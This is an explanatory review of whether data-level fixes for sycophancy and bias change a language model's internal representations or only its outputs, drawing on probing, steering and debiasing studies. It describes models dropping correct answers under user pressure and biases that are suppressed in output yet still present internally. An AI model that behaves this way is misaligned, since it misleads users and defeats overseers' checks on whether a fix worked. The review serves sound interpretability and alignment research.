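# Do data-level alignment fixes change a model's internal representations or only its output?

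## The question and the four ways to test it

Developers turn a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, into an assistant by training it further on examples of good conduct. They remove faults they find later in the same way. One well-known fault is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated view when the model would otherwise answer differently. A common remedy is a data-level fix, in which developers add, balance, rewrite or pair training examples until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare. In research on gender bias, some models stopped showing an association in their output, but researchers could still read it from the models' internal activity. Researchers don't yet know how far the same holds for fixes aimed at sycophancy and dishonesty. The answer matters to anyone who relies on a fix outside the conditions in which its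 developers checked it.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks which pair lived closer together in time, the Stegosaurus and the T-Rex or the T-Rex and humans. The model correctly picks the T-Rex and humans. The user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", offering no fact or argument, and the model apologizes and switches to the wrong pair. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, the small open model Gemma-3-4B gave up 40.7% of its initially correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B gave up 51.7%.

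Suppose a developer trains the model on several thousand conversations in which the assistant keeps its correct answer. When the user expresses the same doubt, the model now stays with the T-Rex and humans. The training may have removed the pull toward agreement, or the pull may remain and the model may have learned something that outweighs it. These two cases look the same in the conversations the developer checks, but the model's answers could differ between them when a user words the doubt differently, or after later training for an unrelated purpose. It therefore helps to distinguish the behaviour, which is what the model does, from the tendency, which is whatever inside the model makes that behaviour likely.

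### How developers change the data

An early and much-used recipe comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They built examples in which the right answer depends only on whether a claim is true, not on the user's opinion of it. To make the claims, they used labelled items from 17 public language datasets. If a dataset labels "this movie is great" as positive, that gives one true claim (the sentence is positive sentiment) and one false claim (it is not). They then put each claim into a fixed template, in which an invented professor with a PhD in linguistics agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks for the model's view.

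Wei and colleagues next removed the opinions from 100,000 examples, tested each model on the claims alone, and discarded the claims that the model got wrong. They reasoned that a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true cannot learn that its truth is independent of the user, and may learn to answer at random whenever an opinion appears. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps. Training took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, with 540 billion.

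On questions of politics, philosophy and research opinion, where no answer is correct, the trained models matched the user's view 4.7 to 10.0% less often. Wei and colleagues also tested the models on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, each endorsed by a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor. Before the fix, the models tended to agree with the user, although most rejected the same sums almost every time when no user gave an opinion. After the fix, all but the smallest model scored close to perfect, even though the training data contained no arithmetic.

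The smallest model did the opposite and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues used a single prompt format and did not test whether the trained models would agree with a user about a correct sum, so a model that had only learned to contradict the user would have scored just as well on the arithmetic. They measured only the models' answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reran the experiment on SmolLM, a small open model, and reduced its sycophancy from 24% to 1% on 100 test items, though these were of the same true-or-false kind as the training items.

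There is some evidence for the worry about contradiction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured four open models under pressure from a user who named a wrong answer, and found that the models abandoned between 17.1% and 73.6% of their correct answers. They then trained the models to hold firm. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often after the training, but it also became about 50 points worse at correcting its own mistakes when it received real evidence. On all four datasets, Qwen3-8B, which had been the firmest model, gave way more often after the training.

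Ma and colleagues used preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method for training on these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to a reference copy of itself.

Consistency training trains a model to respond to a prompt with an added cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. A cue is text, such as "I think the answer is B", that points to an answer without giving evidence for it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that matches the model's written responses with one that matches its internal activations.

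### Reading what is inside

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines each list. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, calls the list at one layer and one token an activation. It calls the sequence of activations at one token across the layers that token's residual stream. A model's representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations it produces there for that input.

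Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads working side by side, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the numbers at a single token. Both parts add their result to the list h that is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

h′ = h + attention(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

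Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a signal from an early layer can stay there for many layers, whether or not any later component uses it.

The standard tool for finding such signals is the linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it for image networks. For a yes-or-no property, a probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w holds one weight per number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe separately and leave the model unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers. A successful probe shows that the model contains information about the property at that point. Genadi and colleagues, for example, distinguished sycophantic from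 firm answers with 99.6% accuracy using the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma-3.

Accuracy depends on the cutoff score that separates yes from no, so many papers instead report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

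A high score still needs a control, because a probe with enough input features can fit meaningless labels. A probe can also predict meaningful labels for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Alain and Bengio tested probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A property therefore counts as decodable only if a probe predicts it better than a suitable control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

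There is a still simpler way to find a property. Take the average activation over examples that have it, take the average over examples that lack it, and subtract:

w = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

The result is the difference-of-means direction. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. A model caved (switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in the cue) on two prompts with activations (4, 3) and (4, 5), and held firm on two with activations (0, 3) and (4, 1). The averages are (4, 4) and (2, 2), so their difference is w = (2, 2). An activation's score is the sum of its numbers after each is multiplied by the matching number in w. The caving examples score 14 and 18, and the firm ones score 6 and 10. The direction separates the two groups, which neither number does on its own. The AUROC is 1 because the caving example scores higher in all four pairings of a caving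 example with a firm one. If the first caving example had scored 9, it would have been above only one of the firm examples, and the AUROC would be 0.75 because three of the four pairs would be in the correct order.

The method still works well on real activations, which have thousands of numbers. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared cases where a model agrees with a user who is wrong, for example one who says that 18 − 12 = 5, with cases where it agrees with a user who is right. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and "knowing" means only that here. The output repeats the user's claim in both cases, but directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B separated the two with an AUROC above 0.97.

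### Changing what is inside

Finding a signal leaves open whether the model uses it. To learn that, researchers alter activations while the model runs and watch the output.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation: h_new = h + αw. With α = −1, the caving activation (4, 3) from the example becomes (2, 1), and its score falls from 14 to 6. If the direction drives caving, a negative α should make the model cave less and a positive one should make it cave more. Projection ablation removes the activation's component along the direction and leaves the rest: h_new = h − (h·w / w·w) w. For (4, 3), this subtracts 14/8 of (2, 2) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has a score of zero. Every other activation also has a score of zero after ablation, so later layers can get no information from that direction, though the same information may be available along another one.

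In activation patching, researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, save the model's activations on the first, paste some of them into a run on the second, and measure how much the answer changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Irpan and colleagues took activations from clean arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts and pasted them into prompts with a sycophantic cue. Without patching, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested wrong answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% with every layer patched and 65% with only layer 20 patched.

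Pasting clean activations into a cued run shows what is sufficient to restore the good answer, while pasting cued activations into a clean run shows what is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two methods can pick out different components. They also warn that some models have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. These backups can make a component look less important than it is, and in one study they restored about 70% of the lost effect.

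These interventions often give different results from probes. Genadi and colleagues' probes reached 97.3% accuracy on Gemma's MLP layers, but steering along the directions the probes found made the model give up slightly more correct answers (43.9%, up from 40.7%). Steering a small set of attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Steering Llama's MLP layers lowered it to 44.4%, but a random direction in the same layers did almost as well, at 44.7%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for true-or-false answers. Removing internal features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of the model's answers, compared with 13 to 27% for features that both the probe and the model relied on.

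### Four tests for a fix

With these tools a researcher can put four separate questions to a model before and after a fix.

The output test checks whether the behaviour has become rarer. It is the easiest of the four to run and the one developers normally report. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, show why it can mislead even about the model's output. They measure a model's lead, meaning the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, without and then with the suggestion. The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead, so it can switch less often because it has become surer of its answers, even though the user's claim moves it as much as before.

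The decoding test is whether a probe can still read the property from the activations after the fix. The choice of property matters a lot, because a probe for "this model is about to cave" needs examples of caving, and a successful fix leaves few of them. Researchers therefore tend to label the prompts instead, for instance by whether the user's opinion is right, or to reuse a direction found before the fix.

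The causal test is whether the components that produced the behaviour before the fix can still produce it. Researchers ablate, steer or patch those attention heads or directions in the fixed model and compare the effect with that of the same intervention on the model before the fix.

The recovery test measures whether the behaviour returns under further training, and how fast. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) runs it in two ways, by training on the data that first produced the bad behaviour and by training on unrelated reasoning problems. The first needs a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, since bad data can teach it to such a model too. If the behaviour returns faster than a new model learns it, this suggests that the tendency survived the fix.

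A toy example shows how a fix can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the correct answer has a logit 2 higher than answer B's, which makes it about seven times as probable. When the prompt contains "I think the answer is B", one attention head lowers that lead by 3, to −1, and the model switches to B. Three different fixes would prevent the switch.

| | Lead with the cue | Is the cue decodable? | Lead with the cue and the old head ablated | Shift that brings caving back |
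|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 2 − 3 = −1 | Yes | 2 | None needed |
| Raise the original lead to 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Yes | 4 | More than 1 |
| Add a new head that pushes back by 2 | 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 | Yes | 4 | More than 1 |
| Cut the old head's push to 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 | Yes | 2 | More than 2 |

All three fixes pass the output test but fail the decoding test. The cue is part of the prompt, and a model that processes the prompt will normally represent it, whatever it does with the information. In the causal test, ablating the old head still moves the answer by 3 under the first two fixes but has no effect under the last. If further training shifted each of these quantities at the same speed, caving would also take twice as long to return after the last fix.

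Trained networks show such splits too. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to cut sycophancy in Mistral-7B from 28% to 2%, while a probe's reading hardly changed. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) tracked, step by step, a network trained first on an artificial grammar and then on a version with some rules deleted. The network stopped producing the deleted rules while a probe could still read the corresponding representations almost perfectly. The experimenters then retrained the network on the original grammar and counted the steps until it produced the deleted rules nearly as often as before. The longer the rules had been suppressed, the more steps this took, and the number began to rise while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from scratch,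 because the network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that the old representation is gone.

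## What research on gender bias found

The worry that a fix can hide a tendency without removing it is older than today's chatbots, and its best-known form comes from research on word embeddings. A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. A program learns these vectors from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so stereotypes in the text shape the vectors too. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used embeddings trained on Google News to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" and got "homemaker".

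### Word embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing such stereotypes. Both methods relied on a definition of bias from Bolukbasi and colleagues. With every vector scaled to length one, the bias of a word w is its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she":

bias(w) = w · (he − she).

A positive value means the word is closer to "he", a negative value means it is closer to "she", and zero means it is equally close to both.

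Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word embeddings that had already been trained. They estimated a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and set each neutral word's component along that direction to zero. They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained new embeddings with a modified loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. Their loss pushed gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users could drop that number. Both methods left the training text unchanged, so neither was a data-level fix.

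Both methods worked well by the projection definition, but Gonen and Goldberg objected that the words had kept most of their distances from one another. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the gender direction runs along the first. "Nurse" is (−3, 4), "receptionist" is (−2, 5), "captain" is (3, −4) and "engineer" is (2, −5). Setting the first number to zero leaves 4, 5, −4 and −5 in the second. All four words now have a bias of zero, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain" because the second number was already correlated with the first.

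Gonen and Goldberg tested whether real embeddings behave this way. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words by the original definition and had an algorithm sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. They also measured the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had originally been male-biased, and correlated it with the word's own original bias. Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict whether a word was originally male-biased or female-biased, and tested it on 4,000 others.

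| Test | Bolukbasi method: before | After | Zhao method: ordinary embeddings | Debiased embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation between neighbours and original bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on the clustering and classifier tests. The figures describe the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, so they probably overstate how much gender anyone could recover from an average word. But these words also matter most in practice. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-screening program that learns from past decisions to favour men. It could use stereotyped words as cues even if none of them was closer to "he" than to "she". In their account, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association,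 and removing it leaves most of the association in place.

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) ran similar tests on a data-level fix called counterfactual data augmentation. It adds a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". Swapping a list of 124 word pairs did not break up the clusters of stereotyped words. They then swapped first names as well, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. That cut their measure of clustering by an average of 49% across a news corpus and Wikipedia.

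Swapping names mattered because an earlier version of the method did not swap pronouns that referred to a named person. A passage about Tom, a powerful executive, was copied unchanged, so "he" appeared beside "executive" twice as often in the training text. Which kind of method worked better depended on the test. On Wikipedia, a projection method extended with the same names did best at removing direct associations, such as between male words and mathematics, but only the name swaps loosened the clusters.

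Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings against a second network that was trained to predict gender from them. This reduced clustering accuracy to 66%, compared with 88.9% for the projection method on the same text. The text was a single novella with 1,312 usable words, so the result is only suggestive.

### Debiased training data

Word embeddings have no behaviour until someone builds them into a system. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) is a closer precedent for alignment fixes. The researchers changed a model's training data and then measured both its answers and its representations. They fine-tuned (further trained) RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into vectors for other programs to use, on two tasks.

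In the occupation task, the model reads a short biography and picks the person's profession from a fixed list. For each profession, Orgad and colleagues took the percentage of women whom the model classified correctly and subtracted the percentage of men. They correlated this gap with the share of women in that profession in the training data. A score near 1 means that the model classifies women more accurately in mostly female professions and men more accurately in mostly male ones. The gaps may still be large when the score is near 0, but they don't follow that pattern.

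In the coreference task, the model works out whom a pronoun refers to, for example whether "she" in a sentence about a physician and a secretary means the physician. The bias score is the model's accuracy on sentences that fit stereotypes minus its accuracy on sentences that go against them, with both accuracies measured on a scale of 0 to 100.

Orgad and colleagues tried several data-level fixes. For occupations, they balanced the number of women and men in each profession by either discarding biographies (subsampling) or repeating them (oversampling). They also tried scrubbing, which deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". For coreference, they used counterfactual augmentation and anonymization, which removes names.

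To measure how easily a linear probe could read gender from the representations, they used compression, a quantity based on a 2020 method by Voita and Titov. Imagine sending the gender labels of many biographies to someone who already has the model's activations. Without a probe, each label costs one bit. With a probe, the sender transmits a small first block at one bit per label, and both sides train the same probe on it. They use the probe's predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. Compression is the cost without a probe divided by the cost with one:

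compression = L_uniform / L_online.

In an example with 1,000 labels, the first 20 take 20 bits to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 980 take 0.152 bits each, or 149 bits in all. The total is 169 bits and the compression is 5.9. If a second probe performs at chance until it has been trained on 460 labels and reaches 0.9 after that, the total is 460 + 540 × 0.152 = 542 bits and the compression is 1.8. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed far more examples, so gender was harder to extract.

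One experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows that a data-level fix can work without changing the representations. They froze RoBERTa and trained only a linear classification layer on top of it. Training on subsampled biographies instead of the ordinary ones lowered the occupation score from 0.84 to 0.16 and raised accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Because RoBERTa was frozen, gender was exactly as easy to read from its activations in both cases, but the layer trained on subsampled biographies learned to use those activations in a less biased way.

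Fine-tuning a whole model on debiased data could reduce bias in the lower layers, the final layer or both. To find out which, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa on debiased data, froze it, and trained a new classification layer on the original biased data. This is a narrow test of recovery, since retraining a whole language model gives the old behaviour many more ways to return. If the fix had reduced bias in the lower layers, the new layer should have shown less bias than one trained on top of a model that had not been debiased.

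Subsampling cut the occupation score from 0.763 to 0.319, but retraining the final layer brought it back to 0.704. Counterfactual augmentation cut the coreference gap from 6.63 to 2.30 points, and retraining raised it only to 3.67. Retraining also shifts the undebiased models a little, to 0.777 and 6.07, so a fair comparison uses those as the new baselines. The share of the original reduction that survived is then

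share kept = (undebiased after retraining − debiased after retraining) / (undebiased − debiased).

For subsampling, this is (0.777 − 0.704) / (0.763 − 0.319), or about 16%. For counterfactual augmentation, it is (6.07 − 3.67) / (6.63 − 2.30), or about 55%. The rest of this table comes from the same calculation on the other averages that Orgad and colleagues report.

| Task and training data | Gender compression | Bias score | After retraining the last layer | Share of reduction kept |
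|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, original | 4.12 | 0.763 | 0.777 | |
| Occupation, subsampled | 3.57 | 0.319 | 0.704 | 16% |
| Occupation, scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.704 | 0.714 | All of a small reduction |
| Occupation, oversampled | 8.52 | 0.729 | 0.813 | None |
| Coreference, original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 | |
| Coreference, augmented | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 | 55% |
| Coreference, augmented and anonymized | 1.54 | 2.42 | 2.86 | 76% |
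| Coreference, anonymized only | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 | No reduction to keep |

The precedent is therefore mixed, and the method matters greatly. The difference between subsampling and augmentation could come from the tasks, but scrubbing and subsampling differ just as sharply within one task. This is clearest on another of the paper's measures, the sufficiency gap, which compares the true professions of men and women who receive the same prediction. Scrubbing lowered the gap from 9.45 to 4.93, and 99% of that reduction remained after retraining. Subsampling lowered it to 1.22, but only 16% of that reduction remained. These percentages also depend on the measure. Subsampling kept 40% of its reduction in the total size of the gaps in correct classification across professions.

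Orgad and colleagues suggest why the two fixes differ. Subsampling leaves gendered words in the biographies but breaks their link with profession, so they don't help the model predict profession while it trains on that data. Scrubbing removes the words but leaves gender correlated with profession, and the model can still infer gender from other words. Even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men. After scrubbing, a probe identified the person's gender 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing.

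Even a RoBERTa model with random weights had a gender compression of 5.61 on the biographies, compared with 4.12 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, because random layers pass on some information from words like "he" and "she". The fact that a probe can detect gender in a subsampled model is therefore poor evidence that a stereotype remains. The retraining result is better evidence because it shows how a new layer uses the information.

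These experiments also differ from most alignment fixes in timing. Orgad and colleagues started each model from the same pretrained RoBERTa and debiased the data for its first fine-tuning. In the coreference task, the pretrained model had a compression of 0.96, which means that the probe did slightly worse than guessing when it predicted the stereotyped gender of professions it had not seen. Fine-tuning raised compression to 1.98 with ordinary data and to 1.50 with augmented data. Augmentation thus kept part of a bias from forming, whereas a developer who corrects sycophancy usually starts with a model that is already sycophantic.

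Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, found that the timing of counterfactual augmentation can make a large difference to a model's internal representations. They applied it to BERT-large either during pretraining or afterwards. Gender compression in the final layer fell from 23.08 to 11.98 with augmentation during pretraining, but only to 20.34 with later augmentation. Despite this difference, both versions rose from 58.7 to about 84 on DiFair, a benchmark of gender neutrality on which 100 is ideal. On another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, only the version augmented during pretraining improved.

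### When a fix makes a bias easier to read

A fix can even make the unwanted property easier to decode from the model's internal representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines shortcuts in datasets rather than social stereotypes. In one task, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. Models often answer yes whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second, which is wrong for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

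The methods that Mendelson and Belinkov tested change the training loss. They train a weak model that relies on the shortcut, then use its predictions to tell the main model which examples to learn from. In one version, the main model's loss on an example is

loss = −(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example that the shortcut gets right with p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01. One where the shortcut fails, with p_b = 0.2, has a weight of 0.64 and so counts 64 times as much.

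On hard examples designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 38.9%, and one of the best debiased versions scored 74.0%. The compression of word overlap was also higher in the debiased version, at 4.9 compared with 3.2. In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, the shortcut was more readable in the more robust models, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, but compression also rose when Mendelson and Belinkov kept one method and increased γ from 1 to 4, which makes it less likely that the pattern is due to chance. Other properties, such as verb tense and the number of the subject, became hardly any easier to read.

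Mendelson and Belinkov concluded that unbiased predictions don't reliably indicate unbiased representations. They added that it isn't necessarily bad if a shortcut becomes easier to read from a model's representations. Detecting when words overlap may help a model avoid being misled by the overlap. The same could be true of sycophancy, where a model that has learned to discount the user's opinion might represent that opinion more clearly than before.

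### Internal bias and bias in use

All this assumes that internal bias affects what a system does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They measured internal bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. They made embeddings both more and less biased, used them in systems for coreference and hate speech detection, and measured the gaps in those systems' accuracy.

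The researchers changed word embeddings in two ways. A data-level method removed up to 5% of the training text to balance sentences for and against a stereotype, and a second method adjusted the vectors after training. They found no relationship between WEAT, which measures bias in embeddings, and bias in the applied task that held across all conditions. In coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation for one type of embedding and none for another. For one measure of gender bias in English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted the vectors and negative when they balanced the text.

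Part of the problem was a mismatch between the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the applications. The correlations became moderate to high for coreference but stayed close to zero for hate speech. The results for compression also depend on the data used to measure it. In Orgad and colleagues' coreference task, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the bias score, but they had computed both on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) recalculated the correlations for their occupation task, measuring compression on a different dataset, and the share for that task fell to 2.5%.

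Even on matching data, the two measures can diverge after a superficial fix. In the occupation task, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the bias score before Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer, and for 30% afterwards. The representations predicted a model's behaviour with a new final layer better than its behaviour with the existing one. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes similarly mixed results for pretrained language models, with weak links between internal and applied bias in some fine-tuning studies and stronger links in studies of prompting.

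### Erasing a direction outright

If a data-level fix leaves a property readable, a developer could remove it from the activations directly. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced one method for this, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats on what is left until no linear classifier does better than chance.

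*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the repetition with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average activation. The projection ablation described earlier meets this condition if it removes the difference-of-means direction for the same two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues' edit was not guaranteed to meet it, because their direction came from ten word pairs rather than from the averages of the stereotyped words. In the four-word example above, the group averages are still 4.5 and −4.5 after the edit.

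Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For an activation x with overall mean μ, it computes

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. *LEACE* also describes a procedure that applies the formula at every layer in turn, to stop later layers from rebuilding the concept.

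*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE's guarantee is limited, because it removes at most one direction for a property with two values, and a score can still distinguish two groups under AUROC when their averages are equal. For example, if one group has scores of −1, −1 and 2 and the other has three scores of 0, both average 0. But a member of the first group outscores a member of the second in only three of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.33 rather than the 0.5 of an uninformative score.

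Gender information can also remain within subgroups. For example, one value in the activations could be 1 for female nurses and male engineers and −1 for male nurses and female engineers. If the four groups are the same size, the value averages 0 for both men and women, but anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from it. A later layer that combines the value with profession could do the same.

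### Tests on large language models

Most of the experiments so far used word embeddings or small models that don't generate text. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) looked for hidden bias in current chat models, testing race instead of gender. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. Gemma-3-12B approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names.

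Inside the model, the average difference between paired activations grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. Even at its largest, it was only about 1% of the size of the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the model by adding 40 times this difference vector in the middle layers. For 32 approved applications with White-associated names, this turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering denied applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5-14B the asymmetry was reversed, and in Llama-3.1-8B steering didn't reliably reverse decisions.

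Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that training had suppressed a bias without eliminating it. Their results show that the model represents the racial association of a name and that a strong enough push along that direction changes its decisions. The results are weaker evidence of a masked bias, because a push 40 times the normal difference is far larger than any an ordinary application produces. As a control, the researchers steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which had much less effect, but those vectors were much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a smaller push. The pretrained version of Gemma also approved every application, whatever the credit score, so these decisions showed no earlier discrimination for later training to hide.

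In the draft, Tripathy and Buckmann also retrained 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications, with a loss that rewarded the model for denying applicants with Black-associated names. The model soon began denying them. Tripathy and Buckmann did not repeat the experiment on a model without a hidden bias, which might have learned this just as fast, because the task only requires telling the names apart.

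*Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports nearly the reverse. It compares base models with versions trained to be safe and helpful, and has each describe its internal representations of "black" and "white" in ambiguous prompts. The aligned model gave 74.4% fewer descriptions related to race. The training clearly changed the representations in this case, but implicit bias increased. The paper suggests that a model that represents race less is also less likely to detect when a stereotype is affecting its answer.

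## The view that fixes mask the tendency

On the masking view, a data-level fix leaves the tendency in place and teaches the model to keep it out of its answers. If so, the parts of the model that produced the old behaviour should still be there after the fix, and intervening on them should bring the behaviour back. Researchers have reported signs of this for toxic language, sycophancy and political partisanship. Much of the evidence comes from models trained with DPO, and the DPO loss is itself a reason to expect masking.

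### What DPO rewards

For a prompt x, call the preferred answer y₊ and the rejected answer y₋. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the frozen reference copy gives to it. The loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)) ] ).

The expression in square brackets measures how much training has widened the gap between the two answers. Developers typically use the starting model as the reference, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, so the bracket starts at 0 and the loss at log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.05 once the bracket reaches 30, and by then the pair has only about a tenth of its initial effect on the weights. With β = 0.5, the loss gets that low when the bracket reaches 6. Training therefore stops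 closer to the reference model when β is larger.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the loss from an objective in which this anchor is explicit:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. Suppose the reference copy caves on a prompt with probability 0.28, and training cuts this to 0.02. The divergence is 0.02 log(0.02/0.28) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.72) = 0.25, which lowers the reward by 0.025 at β = 0.1. A change that also altered the style or content of the model's other answers would increase this penalty without adding any reward.

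However, the penalty applies to the probabilities of answers, not to weights or activations. A model that reorganized its internal processing would receive the same penalty as one that covered up the old tendency, if both assigned the same probabilities to answers. The argument for masking therefore also depends on how training proceeds. Training moves the weights in small steps away from the reference copy's and slows down once the answers are good enough, so it may well stop at a solution close to where it began.

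A very small change can be enough. *MetaSteer* (2026), which proposes a steering method, points out that the choice between two next tokens depends linearly on the model's final activation h:

log p(a) − log p(b) = h · (u_a − u_b),

where u_a and u_b are the output vectors of the two tokens. Suppose the gap is 1 in favour of "Yes" over "No", and the difference between their output vectors has length 2. Moving h by a length of 1 against that difference changes the gap to −1, and "No" becomes the more likely token. If h has length 100, this is a change of 1%, and every earlier layer can stay as it was. *MetaSteer* accordingly treats DPO as roughly equivalent to adding one fixed direction to the final activation. This is an approximation, because u_a − u_b differs from one pair of tokens to the next. For longer answers, the formula holds exactly only at the point where the two answers first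 diverge.

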